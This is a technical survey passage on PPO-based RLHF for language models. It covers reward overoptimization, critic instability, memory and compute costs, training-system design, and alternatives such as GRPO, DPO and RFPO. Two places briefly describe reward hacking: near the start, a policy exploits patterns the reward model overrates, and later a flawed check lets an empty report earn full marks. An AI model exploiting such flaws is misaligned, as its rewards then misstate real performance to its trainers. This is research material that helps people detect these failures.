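Training losses and reward can mislead trainers who are monitoring a run. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a basic version of PPO. The losses stabilized and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. A growing number of responses received unusually high scores, so a sudden jump in reward can be a bad sign.

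Three other measurements changed clearly as the policy deteriorated:

- Its KL divergence from the reference model grew.
- Its responses became longer.
- Their *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text, so low values suggest that the policy has settled into fixed patterns.

None of these signs proves there is a problem, because a policy has to diverge from the reference model to improve, and longer answers can be better ones. Responses can also get shorter when training fails, as in the long-reasoning collapse that Yuan's team studied, where they became much shorter. Kutalev and Markoff also watched for declines on standard benchmarks, such as the GSM8K mathematics test. Benchmarks have the advantage of not depending on the reward model.

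Zheng and colleagues compared several remedies. Limiting the range of the rewards or advantages helped for a while, but some of these runs showed the same upward trends and seemed likely to collapse later. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long, and the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings. They recommended the KL penalty and used a weight of 0.05. They noted that Anthropic, which used a weight of only 0.001, had found little effect from the penalty.

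### Whether the critic or the update is to blame

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the size of the policy's updates usually causes the unstable training that people blame on critics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with a critic that started out very inaccurate. Over 800 steps, the critic's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55, where 1 would be perfect.

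The critic's average prediction started at −5.5 and matched the average outcome within about 20 steps, while the policy was still frozen. But the critic took hundreds of steps to learn to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. This suggests a critic can correct a uniform offset, like the one in the four-token example, fairly quickly.

The overall level of the critic's predictions could also drift again later in training. Correct answers earned 1 and incorrect ones 0, so every prediction should fall between 0 and 1. In tests on responses from ten versions of the policy, the share of predictions outside that range rose from 4% at step 200 to 56% at step 300, even though the critic had become slightly better at ranking the responses.

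Li and colleagues then looked back at 74 of their runs. They counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy fell below 35% or rose above 180% of its starting value.

| Gradient steps per batch | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| More than one | 29 | 23 |
| One, with 1,024 responses per batch | 25 | 0 |
| One, with other batch sizes | 20 | 8 |

Li's team attributes the stability of the single-step runs to small updates averaged over many responses. Clipping cannot be the cause, because it never takes effect when each batch gets only one step. All seven single-step runs of ordinary PPO were stable, and the eight failures combined smaller batches with rewards that the team later abandoned.

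This was not a controlled experiment, because the runs also differed in their starting models, length limits, clipping ranges and rewards. The failures with several steps per batch came from three different starting models, so the starting model probably doesn't explain them. But most of the team's final, more reliable reward designs ran with one step and 1,024 responses, so the benefits of the reward and the update are hard to separate.

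The results are also hard to apply to RLHF. The rewards came from checking answers or, in some runs, from a critic's own predictions, not from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The main experiments had no KL penalty, so the critic did not have to predict future divergence. Taking several steps per batch does not always cause failure in RLHF. Zheng's team did so by sampling 128 responses at a time and training on 32 at a time, and their improved version of PPO stayed stable for 10,000 steps with a KL penalty.

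Errors attributed to the policy update may still come partly from the critic, because a policy that changes slowly is also easier for the critic to track. Many trainers give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy to help it keep up. The critic's rate was 10 times the policy's in Li's PPO runs and about 3 times in Zheng's.

Mathematicians study such arrangements as *two-timescale* methods, in which one quantity changes slowly enough to be treated as nearly fixed while the other updates. *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound* (2019) analyzes linear methods for evaluating a policy and finds that the two quantities eventually stop affecting each other's speed of convergence. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), other work extends the approach to actor-critic methods, where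 the policy learns too. It also notes that most bilevel analyses assume an unconstrained policy problem. This assumption fits the usual KL penalty but not a hard limit on divergence.

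## What it costs to run the models together

Supervised fine-tuning keeps one model in memory and trains it on existing text. PPO keeps four models in memory, trains two of them, and must first generate the text it trains on. It therefore uses more memory and computing time, and some models sit idle until others finish.

### Memory

A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes the usual count for the Adam optimizer when most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers:

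| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |

Training a model takes a total of 16 bytes per parameter. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) uses 18, which would follow from storing the gradient in 32 bits instead of 16. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

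If all four models are the same size, the policy and critic need 18 bytes per parameter each, and the reward and reference models need 2 each. The total is 40 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for models with 7 billion parameters, compared with 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning. A large training GPU often has 80 GB, so just holding the models takes four. With the 16-byte count, the totals are 252 GB and 112 GB, and the ratio hardly changes.

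The critic accounts for 45% of the 280 GB and the two frozen models together for 10%. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, point out that frozen models are easy to move to other hardware or store at lower precision, but doing so can save at most 28 GB here. Using a smaller critic saves much more. By the same count, InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy and reference model and 6-billion-parameter critic and reward model would need about 3,620 GB, compared with 7,000 GB if all four models had 175 billion parameters.

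Li and colleagues, whose *Unlocking the Critic* traced instability to the policy update, made a measurement that supports this kind of accounting. They froze a 4-billion-parameter critic spread over eight GPUs. At 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one, freezing it should save 7.0 GB per GPU. Peak memory fell by 9.4 GB, and they attribute the other 2.4 GB to the critic's *activations*, the intermediate results a network keeps until it has computed its gradients.

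The 280 GB excludes activations, which grow with the number and length of the responses. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 101 GB of activations per GPU even with one response at a time. They scaled this figure up from smaller runs because full PPO required more computing resources than they had.

It also excludes the *key–value cache*, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. A standard transformer stores two vectors per layer for every token. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 4.3 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. Generating 64 such texts at once would take 275 GB, almost as much as the four models. Many newer models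 use smaller caches, and the trainer can free this memory before the updates begin.

### Counting operations

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with P parameters costs about 2PT operations for T tokens. Computing gradients costs about twice as much again, which brings a training pass to 6PT. For models of equal size, the work after generation is then:

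| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Policy's original log probabilities | 2PT |
| Reference model's log probabilities | 2PT |
| Reward model's scores | 2PT |
| Critic's predictions | 2PT |
| Policy update | 6PT |
| Critic update | 6PT |
| Total | 20PT |

Li and colleagues count 16PT because they checked answers with a program and used no KL penalty, so they needed neither a reward model nor a reference model. Many trainers save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. This raises each update to 8PT and the total in the table to 24PT.

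With four passes over each batch, the two updates take 48PT of compute instead of 12PT, while the other tasks still run once. The total is 56PT, 2.8 times the total for a single pass. Four fresh batches with one pass each would take 80PT and need four rounds of generation.

### Where the time goes

Li's team measured each stage with a 4-billion-parameter policy and critic on eight A100 GPUs. Each step used 1,024 responses, with a limit of 5,120 tokens. These are median times in seconds:

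| Stage | Critic trained | Critic frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 | 176 |
| Policy's original log probabilities | 43 | 42 |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 37 |
| Advantages and copying of weights | 6 | 6 |
| Policy update | 160 | 156 |
| Critic update | 151 | – |
| Whole step | 582 | 421 |

The rule for counting operations works fairly well here. It predicts that the policy update takes 4 times as long as the policy's forward pass when activations are recomputed, and the measured ratio was 3.7. Freezing the critic shortened the step by 28%.

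A run of 300 steps took 388 GPU-hours when the critic was trained during the run and 281 when it was frozen. But the frozen critic had to be trained beforehand, which took 939 GPU-hours, including validation. Freezing it saved 107 GPU-hours per run, so it would take about nine runs to make up for that preparation, although the preparation also produced the policy from which the runs started.

At these speeds, four passes over one batch would take about 1,510 seconds, compared with 2,330 for four fresh batches. Reusing the batch would save about a third of the time if the extra passes were as useful as passes over fresh batches. They may be less useful, because when Li's team took several gradient steps per batch, most of the runs failed.

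Generation requires only about 2PT operations, roughly a tenth of the arithmetic in these runs, but it took 31% of the time. The policy has to generate tokens one at a time, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a response at once. For every token, the GPU reads all the weights from memory. An A100 can read about 2,000 GB per second, so reading the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. Generating many responses together helps because they share each reading of the weights, but the arithmetic takes less time than the reading until there are about 150 of them. However many there are, an 8,192-token response needs at least 56 seconds on one A100.

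### The longest responses

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, found that generation took 80% of training time in an early profile of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 47% to 61% in their own faster system. *BatchGen* (2026) estimates the share at 60% to 80%, and *RollVerify* (2026) cites earlier work that puts it at 70% to 80%.

In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured the share for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several kinds of tasks. An *engine* here is one copy of the generation software with its own hardware.

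| Tasks | Median response, in tokens | 99th percentile | Generation's share of the step | Engine time idle during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 77 | 2,664 | 50% | 17% |
| Mixed tasks | 366 | 6,269 | 76% | 25% |
| Competition mathematics, limit of 8,192 | 5,434 | 8,192 | 66% | 18% |

These runs used GRPO-style training, which has no critic. Adding one would lengthen the rest of the step and so reduce the share of time spent on generation, which helps explain the 31% in Li's runs.

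Gholipour and colleagues conclude that generation takes a larger share of each step as responses get longer, but typical length does not fully explain the share. Generation took a larger share on mixed tasks than on mathematics, even though the median response was much shorter. A few responses were about 17 times as long as the median, and the update could not start until the last response was complete. *BatchGen* describes an extreme case with 256 responses per step, where the last eight or fewer took 30% to 80% of the generation time.

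Distributing the prompts better does not solve this. Generation cannot finish before the longest response does, and Gholipour's team found that in a typical step it finished only about 1% later. Even a scheduler given every response's length in advance performed within 0.2% of the ordinary one.

The remaining options are to generate the longest response faster or to stop it early. Gholipour and colleagues do both. Their system moves other responses off a busy engine to speed up those that remain, and it stops an unfinished response once enough others to the same prompt are complete. Generation time fell by 24% to 34%, and total step time fell by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks. The stopping rule depends on GRPO's groups of responses, so it doesn't transfer directly to PPO with one response per prompt.

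A lower length limit is simpler but can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit for ordinary PPO from 5,120 tokens to 4,096, 300 steps took 327 GPU-hours instead of 388, but average validation accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.6%.

### What whole runs have cost

Stiennon and colleagues reported using about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy with reinforcement learning. That is 7,680 GPU-hours, about 20 times as much as Li's 300-step run, even though the summaries had at most 48 tokens. The comparison is loose because Stiennon's 2020 run used older hardware, a larger model and more responses.

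Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 |
| PPO-ptx | 60 |

PPO-ptx took 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Some of that computation went into the ordinary text that PPO-ptx mixes into training. Reinforcement learning can take a much larger share of training computation today. Besta and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it increased reinforcement learning computation by another order of magnitude for its reasoning model o3.

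### Six tasks that wait for each other

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HetRL*, divide a PPO step into six tasks: generation, three forward passes (reference model, reward model and critic), and two updates (policy and critic). The forward passes need the generated responses, and the updates need the results of the forward passes. In synchronous training, the next round of generation also needs the updated policy. The three forward passes don't depend on one another, and neither do the two updates. He's team therefore estimates the time for a step as

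step time = generation + Φ(three forward passes) + Φ(two updates)

Φ(tasks) = η · longest task + (1 − η) · sum of all tasks

where η is 1 if the tasks run fully in parallel and 0 if they run one after another.

Running tasks in parallel does not reduce the amount of work. In Li's runs, the policy and critic updates ran one after the other on all eight GPUs and took 160 and 151 seconds, or 311 in total. If they ran at the same time on four GPUs each and took twice as long, both would finish after 320 seconds. The four GPUs reserved for the critic would also be idle during the 181 seconds of generation.

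If the models share all the GPUs instead, everything has to fit in the same memory, which leaves less room for the key–value cache. The trainer can divide each model into smaller pieces, but the GPUs then spend more time exchanging data. Hu and colleagues compared the two arrangements. They tuned DeepSpeed-Chat, an existing system that keeps all the models on the same GPUs, and built a system that gives each model its own GPUs and generates text with vLLM, a specialized program. The table shows the seconds needed for 1,024 prompts, using 16 GPUs for the smaller models and 32 for the larger ones.

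| Stage | 7B, shared GPUs | 7B, separate GPUs | 70B, shared GPUs | 70B, separate GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Copying new weights for generation | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Forward passes | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Updates | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

At 7 billion parameters, the separate arrangement made the updates slower, as expected with fewer GPUs for each. It was still 1.8 times as fast overall because generation took less than half as long. At 70 billion, every stage was faster. Part of the gain comes from vLLM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the placement.

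*HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind the verl library, also improved the shared arrangement. The best way to divide the policy's weights among GPUs differs between training and generation, so HybridFlow rearranges them between the two stages without keeping a second copy. It also automates the choice of which models should share GPUs. Its throughput was between 1.53 and 20.57 times that of earlier systems, depending heavily on the model, the algorithm and the system used for comparison.

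He and colleagues extend the search to different kinds of GPUs. The L40S can do slightly more arithmetic per second than the A100 but reads its memory less than half as fast, so it suits updates better than generation. Finding the best assignment is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so their scheduler searches for a good one within a time limit. On 64 GPUs of three types, their system averaged 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems. Much of that advantage came from tests that simulated slow connections between distant data centers. In a single region, the system was 1.51 to 2.05 times as fast as verl in synchronous training.

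### Several models in one network

The four models usually start from similar weights, so storing each one separately is partly redundant. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a network's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. If the policy is the SFT model plus an adapter, the trainer can get the reference model by switching the adapter off. The critic and the reward model can share a network in the same way, which leaves two full networks instead of four.

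Santacroce and colleagues go further with Hydra-PPO. They train a single network to write and score text, then add one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is an average over four datasets, with GPT-4 judging each method against the others.

| Version | Full networks | Adapters | Memory for models | Seconds per response | Win rate |
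|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with adapters | 4 | 2 | 53.2 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 15.9 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% |
| Hydra-PPO with a joint adapter | 1 | 1 | 14.3 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% |

Nearly all the time saved came from generation and the forward passes. Hydra-PPO left enough memory to process four responses at once instead of one. The time for the updates hardly changed.

Sharing the adapter as well saved little more memory and produced a win rate below the supervised model's 48.6%. This fits Stiennon's finding that a critic works better with its own network, and suggests that the main problem is sharing the weights being trained. Sharing the frozen weights may be safer, but perhaps not in small models. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hydra-PPO won 52.3% of comparisons and PPO with four networks won 56.6%. Santacroce's team did not run PPO without adapters, so the experiment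 doesn't show how much the adapters themselves reduce quality.

### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training lets the policy learn from completed responses while others are still unfinished. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), one group of GPUs generates responses, pausing only to load new weights, while another group trains on the completed ones. A slow response therefore doesn't delay training or the next batch.

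*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that does this without separate groups. Generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, and training interrupts generation once enough responses are complete. DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. In a simpler variant, *partial rollouts*, the trainer pauses long responses and resumes them later, so the beginning of a response may come from an older version of the policy than the end.

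The main drawback is stale data, which leaves the critic's targets describing older versions of the policy. He et al. warn that this lowers accuracy, and that keeping separate copies of the policy for generation and training takes more memory. Shah et al. found that some ways of applying the KL penalty became unstable in asynchronous runs. *WAR* (2026) argues for improving synchronous training instead, because it is more stable and its results are easier to reproduce and debug.

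Asynchronous training also may not always keep the generation hardware busy. Gholipour and colleagues measured idle time in AReaL, the open-source framework on which they built their own system. The engines were idle for 17% of the generation period when the data had to be current, 22% when it could be up to one step old, and 27% when it could be up to two steps old. AReaL sent more requests to reduce the trainer's waiting time, but it fixed each request to a single engine, so some engines built up queues while others had no work. On mixed hardware, He and colleagues found that verl's asynchronous version was sometimes slower than its synchronous one.

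### Tuning and failed runs

Srivastava and Aggarwal count five to seven main settings to choose for supervised fine-tuning and often more than twelve for PPO, including the KL coefficient, the clipping range, λ, the weight of the critic's loss and the number of passes over each batch. The PPO settings affect one another. For example, a weaker KL penalty lets the policy drift further, which may call for fewer passes or a faster critic. Trying one alternative value for each of twelve settings, changing one setting at a time, would take about 4,700 GPU-hours if each run used as many as Li's.

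Published measurements of engineers' time are hard to find, but failed runs give some idea of the effort. Of the 74 runs that Li and colleagues reviewed, 31 were counted as failures. The failure count excludes runs that stopped before step 60, such as all three that took 16 gradient steps per batch.

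## Which parts can be removed, and what is lost

Researchers have trained language models with each of these parts removed in turn, so experiments can show which ones RLHF requires. The table lists the main methods and the parts each one keeps.

| Method | Learned reward model | Critic | Reference model | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, several per prompt |
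| GRPO | Yes, or a check of the answer | No | Optional | Yes, several per prompt |
| DPO | No | No | Yes | No |
| Online DPO | Yes, or a check of the answer | No | Yes | Yes, at least two per prompt |
| KL-regularized Q-learning | Yes | Merged with the policy | Yes | Yes |
| PPO with verifiable rewards | No | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| RFPO | No | Frozen, and also supplies the reward | No | Yes |

### Without the critic

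Removing the critic saves the most memory, 45% of the total in the earlier count for four models of equal size. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO replace the critic's predictions with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO to RLHF. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

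Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

The group average includes the response's own reward, which a baseline is not supposed to use, but this does little harm. With four responses per prompt, subtracting the group average from the reward gives exactly three quarters of the RLOO advantage, so the average gradient is smaller but has the right direction, as Wei and colleagues show. Dividing by the standard deviation changes more, because it gives extra weight to prompts whose responses scored almost the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

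Every token of response A gets the same advantage of 1.63, even if A contains a mistake that it later corrects. If all four responses had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. This happens often when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets four identical rewards with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%. A critic that predicted 0.9 would still give each success an advantage of 0.1.

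Sharing one advantage also wastes computation. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, cut mathematics solutions at various points and had a 7-billion-parameter model continue 32 times from each cut. The success rate often settled well before the end, yet the usual update processes every token. Their method updates on an opening portion of each response, with the length chosen at random, and gives more weight to tokens it includes less often. A token included a quarter of the time counts four times as much, which keeps the average gradient unchanged but adds noise. They report large savings in training computation and memory, with accuracy similar to that of other methods without critics.

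Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for a critic to reduce gradient noise. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy than those of a robot policy that starts with random weights. In their PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, and turning off clipping made no meaningful difference. A plain policy gradient with λ = 1 and a learned baseline beat PPO's win rates by 3.2% to 20.3% across their datasets and models. RLOO, which has no critic, also beat PPO on every dataset and model. These experiments used learned reward models and fairly short responses to dialogue and summarization prompts.

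### When a critic is worth its cost

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, by Wei's team, is the broadest comparison of PPO and GRPO, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The team gave both methods the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update, then varied that batch size from 4 to 65,536. They counted a method as ahead only if it led by more than twice the standard error.

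The simplest tasks were swinging up a pole (Pendulum) and making a robot run (HalfCheetah). For mathematics, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. For longer tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO's λ depended on response length, as in VAPO. The three versions tested gave the real outcome a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51% in the advantage of a long response's first token. The lower this weight, the more PPO relies on the critic.

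| Task | PPO, outcome weight 0.005% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
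| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied at 16,384 | PPO ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO loses its lead from 256 | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 | Tied at 2,048 |

The numbers are batch sizes, and "loses its lead" means that PPO and GRPO tied at the largest batch. PPO was usually better with small batches. In mathematics, its best version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048 responses per batch. GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer or more complex.

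Wei's team explains this through the direction of the gradient. Let c be the cosine similarity between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that c is 1 when the directions match. Let ν be the method's noise, measured as the variance divided by the squared length of its average gradient. For a batch of B responses,

expected similarity to the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the similarity above c. For example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses, PPO's similarity is 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 10,000 responses, they are 0.76 and 0.85. The two are equal at about 4,300 responses. Relying less on the critic raises PPO's c, which explains why those versions of PPO stayed competitive with large batches.

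The team checked this account in the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was always less accurate than GRPO's, and it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The formula predicted the measured similarities in HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003. The team made no such measurements for language models.

Using a critic reduced total computation mainly in small training runs. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, but PPO would still use less computation with them included. At 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

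These results may overstate how much a critic helps, because the critic saw reference answers or grading tests, which would not exist for most questions of human preference. The language model runs also used checked rewards without a KL penalty, and each terminal result came from one training run. The findings are still compatible with those of Ahmadian's team, since a critic should help least on short responses.

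### Without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model as well as the critic. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's score is β times its log ratio to the reference model, plus β · log Z. Nobody can compute Z for real responses, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels:

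P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x) ) )

DPO trains the policy with the reward model's usual loss, but replaces the scores with the policy's own log ratios multiplied by β. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log ratio is +3 and the rejected response's is −2. The difference in scores is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. A training step then makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

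The trainer needs no rollouts. Because the responses never change, it can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload that model, leaving one model in memory, as in supervised fine-tuning.

The derivation does not guarantee the same result as RLHF, because the comparisons cover only a few responses. If the chosen response's log ratio were −5 and the rejected response's were −10, the difference would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47, but the chosen response would be less than 1% as likely as it was at the start. The lost probability would go to other responses, perhaps ones nobody has rated. PPO would sample some of these and the reward model would score them, though not always correctly.

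*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) reports signs of this problem on a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. As DPO training went on, the policy got better at predicting preferences between new pairs of responses, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In the paper's RLHF run, which used GRPO, the reward and win rate rose together throughout. At first, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO at the same small KL divergence. This suggests that training directly on human choices is efficient until the policy moves too far from the responses in the data.

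In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward models on the same comparisons they used for DPO. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena.

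The choice of data mattered more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. One advantage of a separate reward model is that it can be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

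Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of fresh responses more clearly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using an answer checker for mathematics and a learned reward model for chat. The starting model wrote the response pairs for offline DPO, and the latest policy wrote them for online DPO. In an intermediate version, they updated the model that wrote the pairs once every 10 training steps.

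| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The large gap is between offline DPO and the methods listed below it, while online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well. Responses did not always have to be completely fresh. Updating the model that generates them only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on MATH-500, but training with that interval was unstable on chat.

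DPO's main weakness therefore seems to be its fixed data, more than its loss. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier supporting findings that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap to PPO, and that PPO on fixed data does about as well as offline DPO. But new responses from the policy must be scored, which usually means bringing back a reward model or an answer checker. He et al. avoid this by scoring new responses with the policy's own log ratios, while also training with ordinary DPO on the human comparisons.

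### Merging the critic with the policy

DPO lets the policy double as a reward model. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, apply a similar idea to individual tokens, so that the policy takes over part of the critic's work. Their method, KLQ, predicts the total reward still to come after choosing token a in state s:

Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

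V(s) comes from an extra output layer on the policy's network. KLQ has no separate loss for the policy. It minimizes the squared difference between Q and a target that blends observed rewards with later predictions, much as GAE does.

Suppose β is 0.1, V is 0.60, and the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to choose a token. Then Q is 0.60 + 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.67. If the target is 0.90, training raises both V and the token's probability. If other tokens in the same state have lower targets, training on them lowers V again, and the log ratios come to represent the differences between tokens.

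Brown's team proved that a version of KLQ that moves each prediction only a fraction α of the way to its target matches a modified PPO. The modified PPO replaces clipping with a penalty on divergence from the previous policy, with weight β(1 − α)/α. The experiments used α = 1, which makes this penalty zero.

With 1-billion-parameter models, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards on summarization and dialogue, with similar KL divergences and the same computation per update. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. KLQ still needs the reward model, the reference model and a prediction of future reward. The policy and critic therefore do not need separate losses, but the experiments are too small to settle whether merging them is better.

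### Without a learned reward

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. With these *verifiable rewards*, training needs no human comparisons or reward model, and so avoids the reward model's learned errors. The policy can still be trained with PPO, GRPO or online DPO.

The checks can still be wrong. Lanchantin's answer checker had to treat 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. Wei's team excluded one terminal task from testing because missing data let an empty report get full marks. A policy could learn to exploit such a mistake the way it exploits a reward model.

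Many tasks have no suitable check. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that qualities such as helpfulness and humor require judgments of preference. Even within mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that asked for proofs, because comparing final answers cannot verify a proof. (A proof checker can, but only if the proof is written in a formal language.) They also removed multiple-choice questions, because the policy could guess the answers. About half of the remaining problems in each batch gave no training signal because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

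Rewarding correct mathematics did not teach the model much about chat:

| Online DPO training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat alone made the model much worse at mathematics. The run that combined chat and mathematics kept nearly all of the gains in both, with the checker scoring mathematics and the reward model scoring chat. Verifiable rewards replace the learned reward only for the tasks they cover.

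### One frozen critic as reward and baseline

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li et al.) removes the answer checker from the training loop and keeps the critic. At λ = 1, a critic trained on checked answers learns to predict the probability that a response will be correct. Its prediction at the last token can therefore serve as the reward, and its earlier predictions as baselines. The paper's method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), freezes the critic and uses it for both. "Reward-free" describes only this last stage, since the critic was first trained on about 560,000 checked responses.

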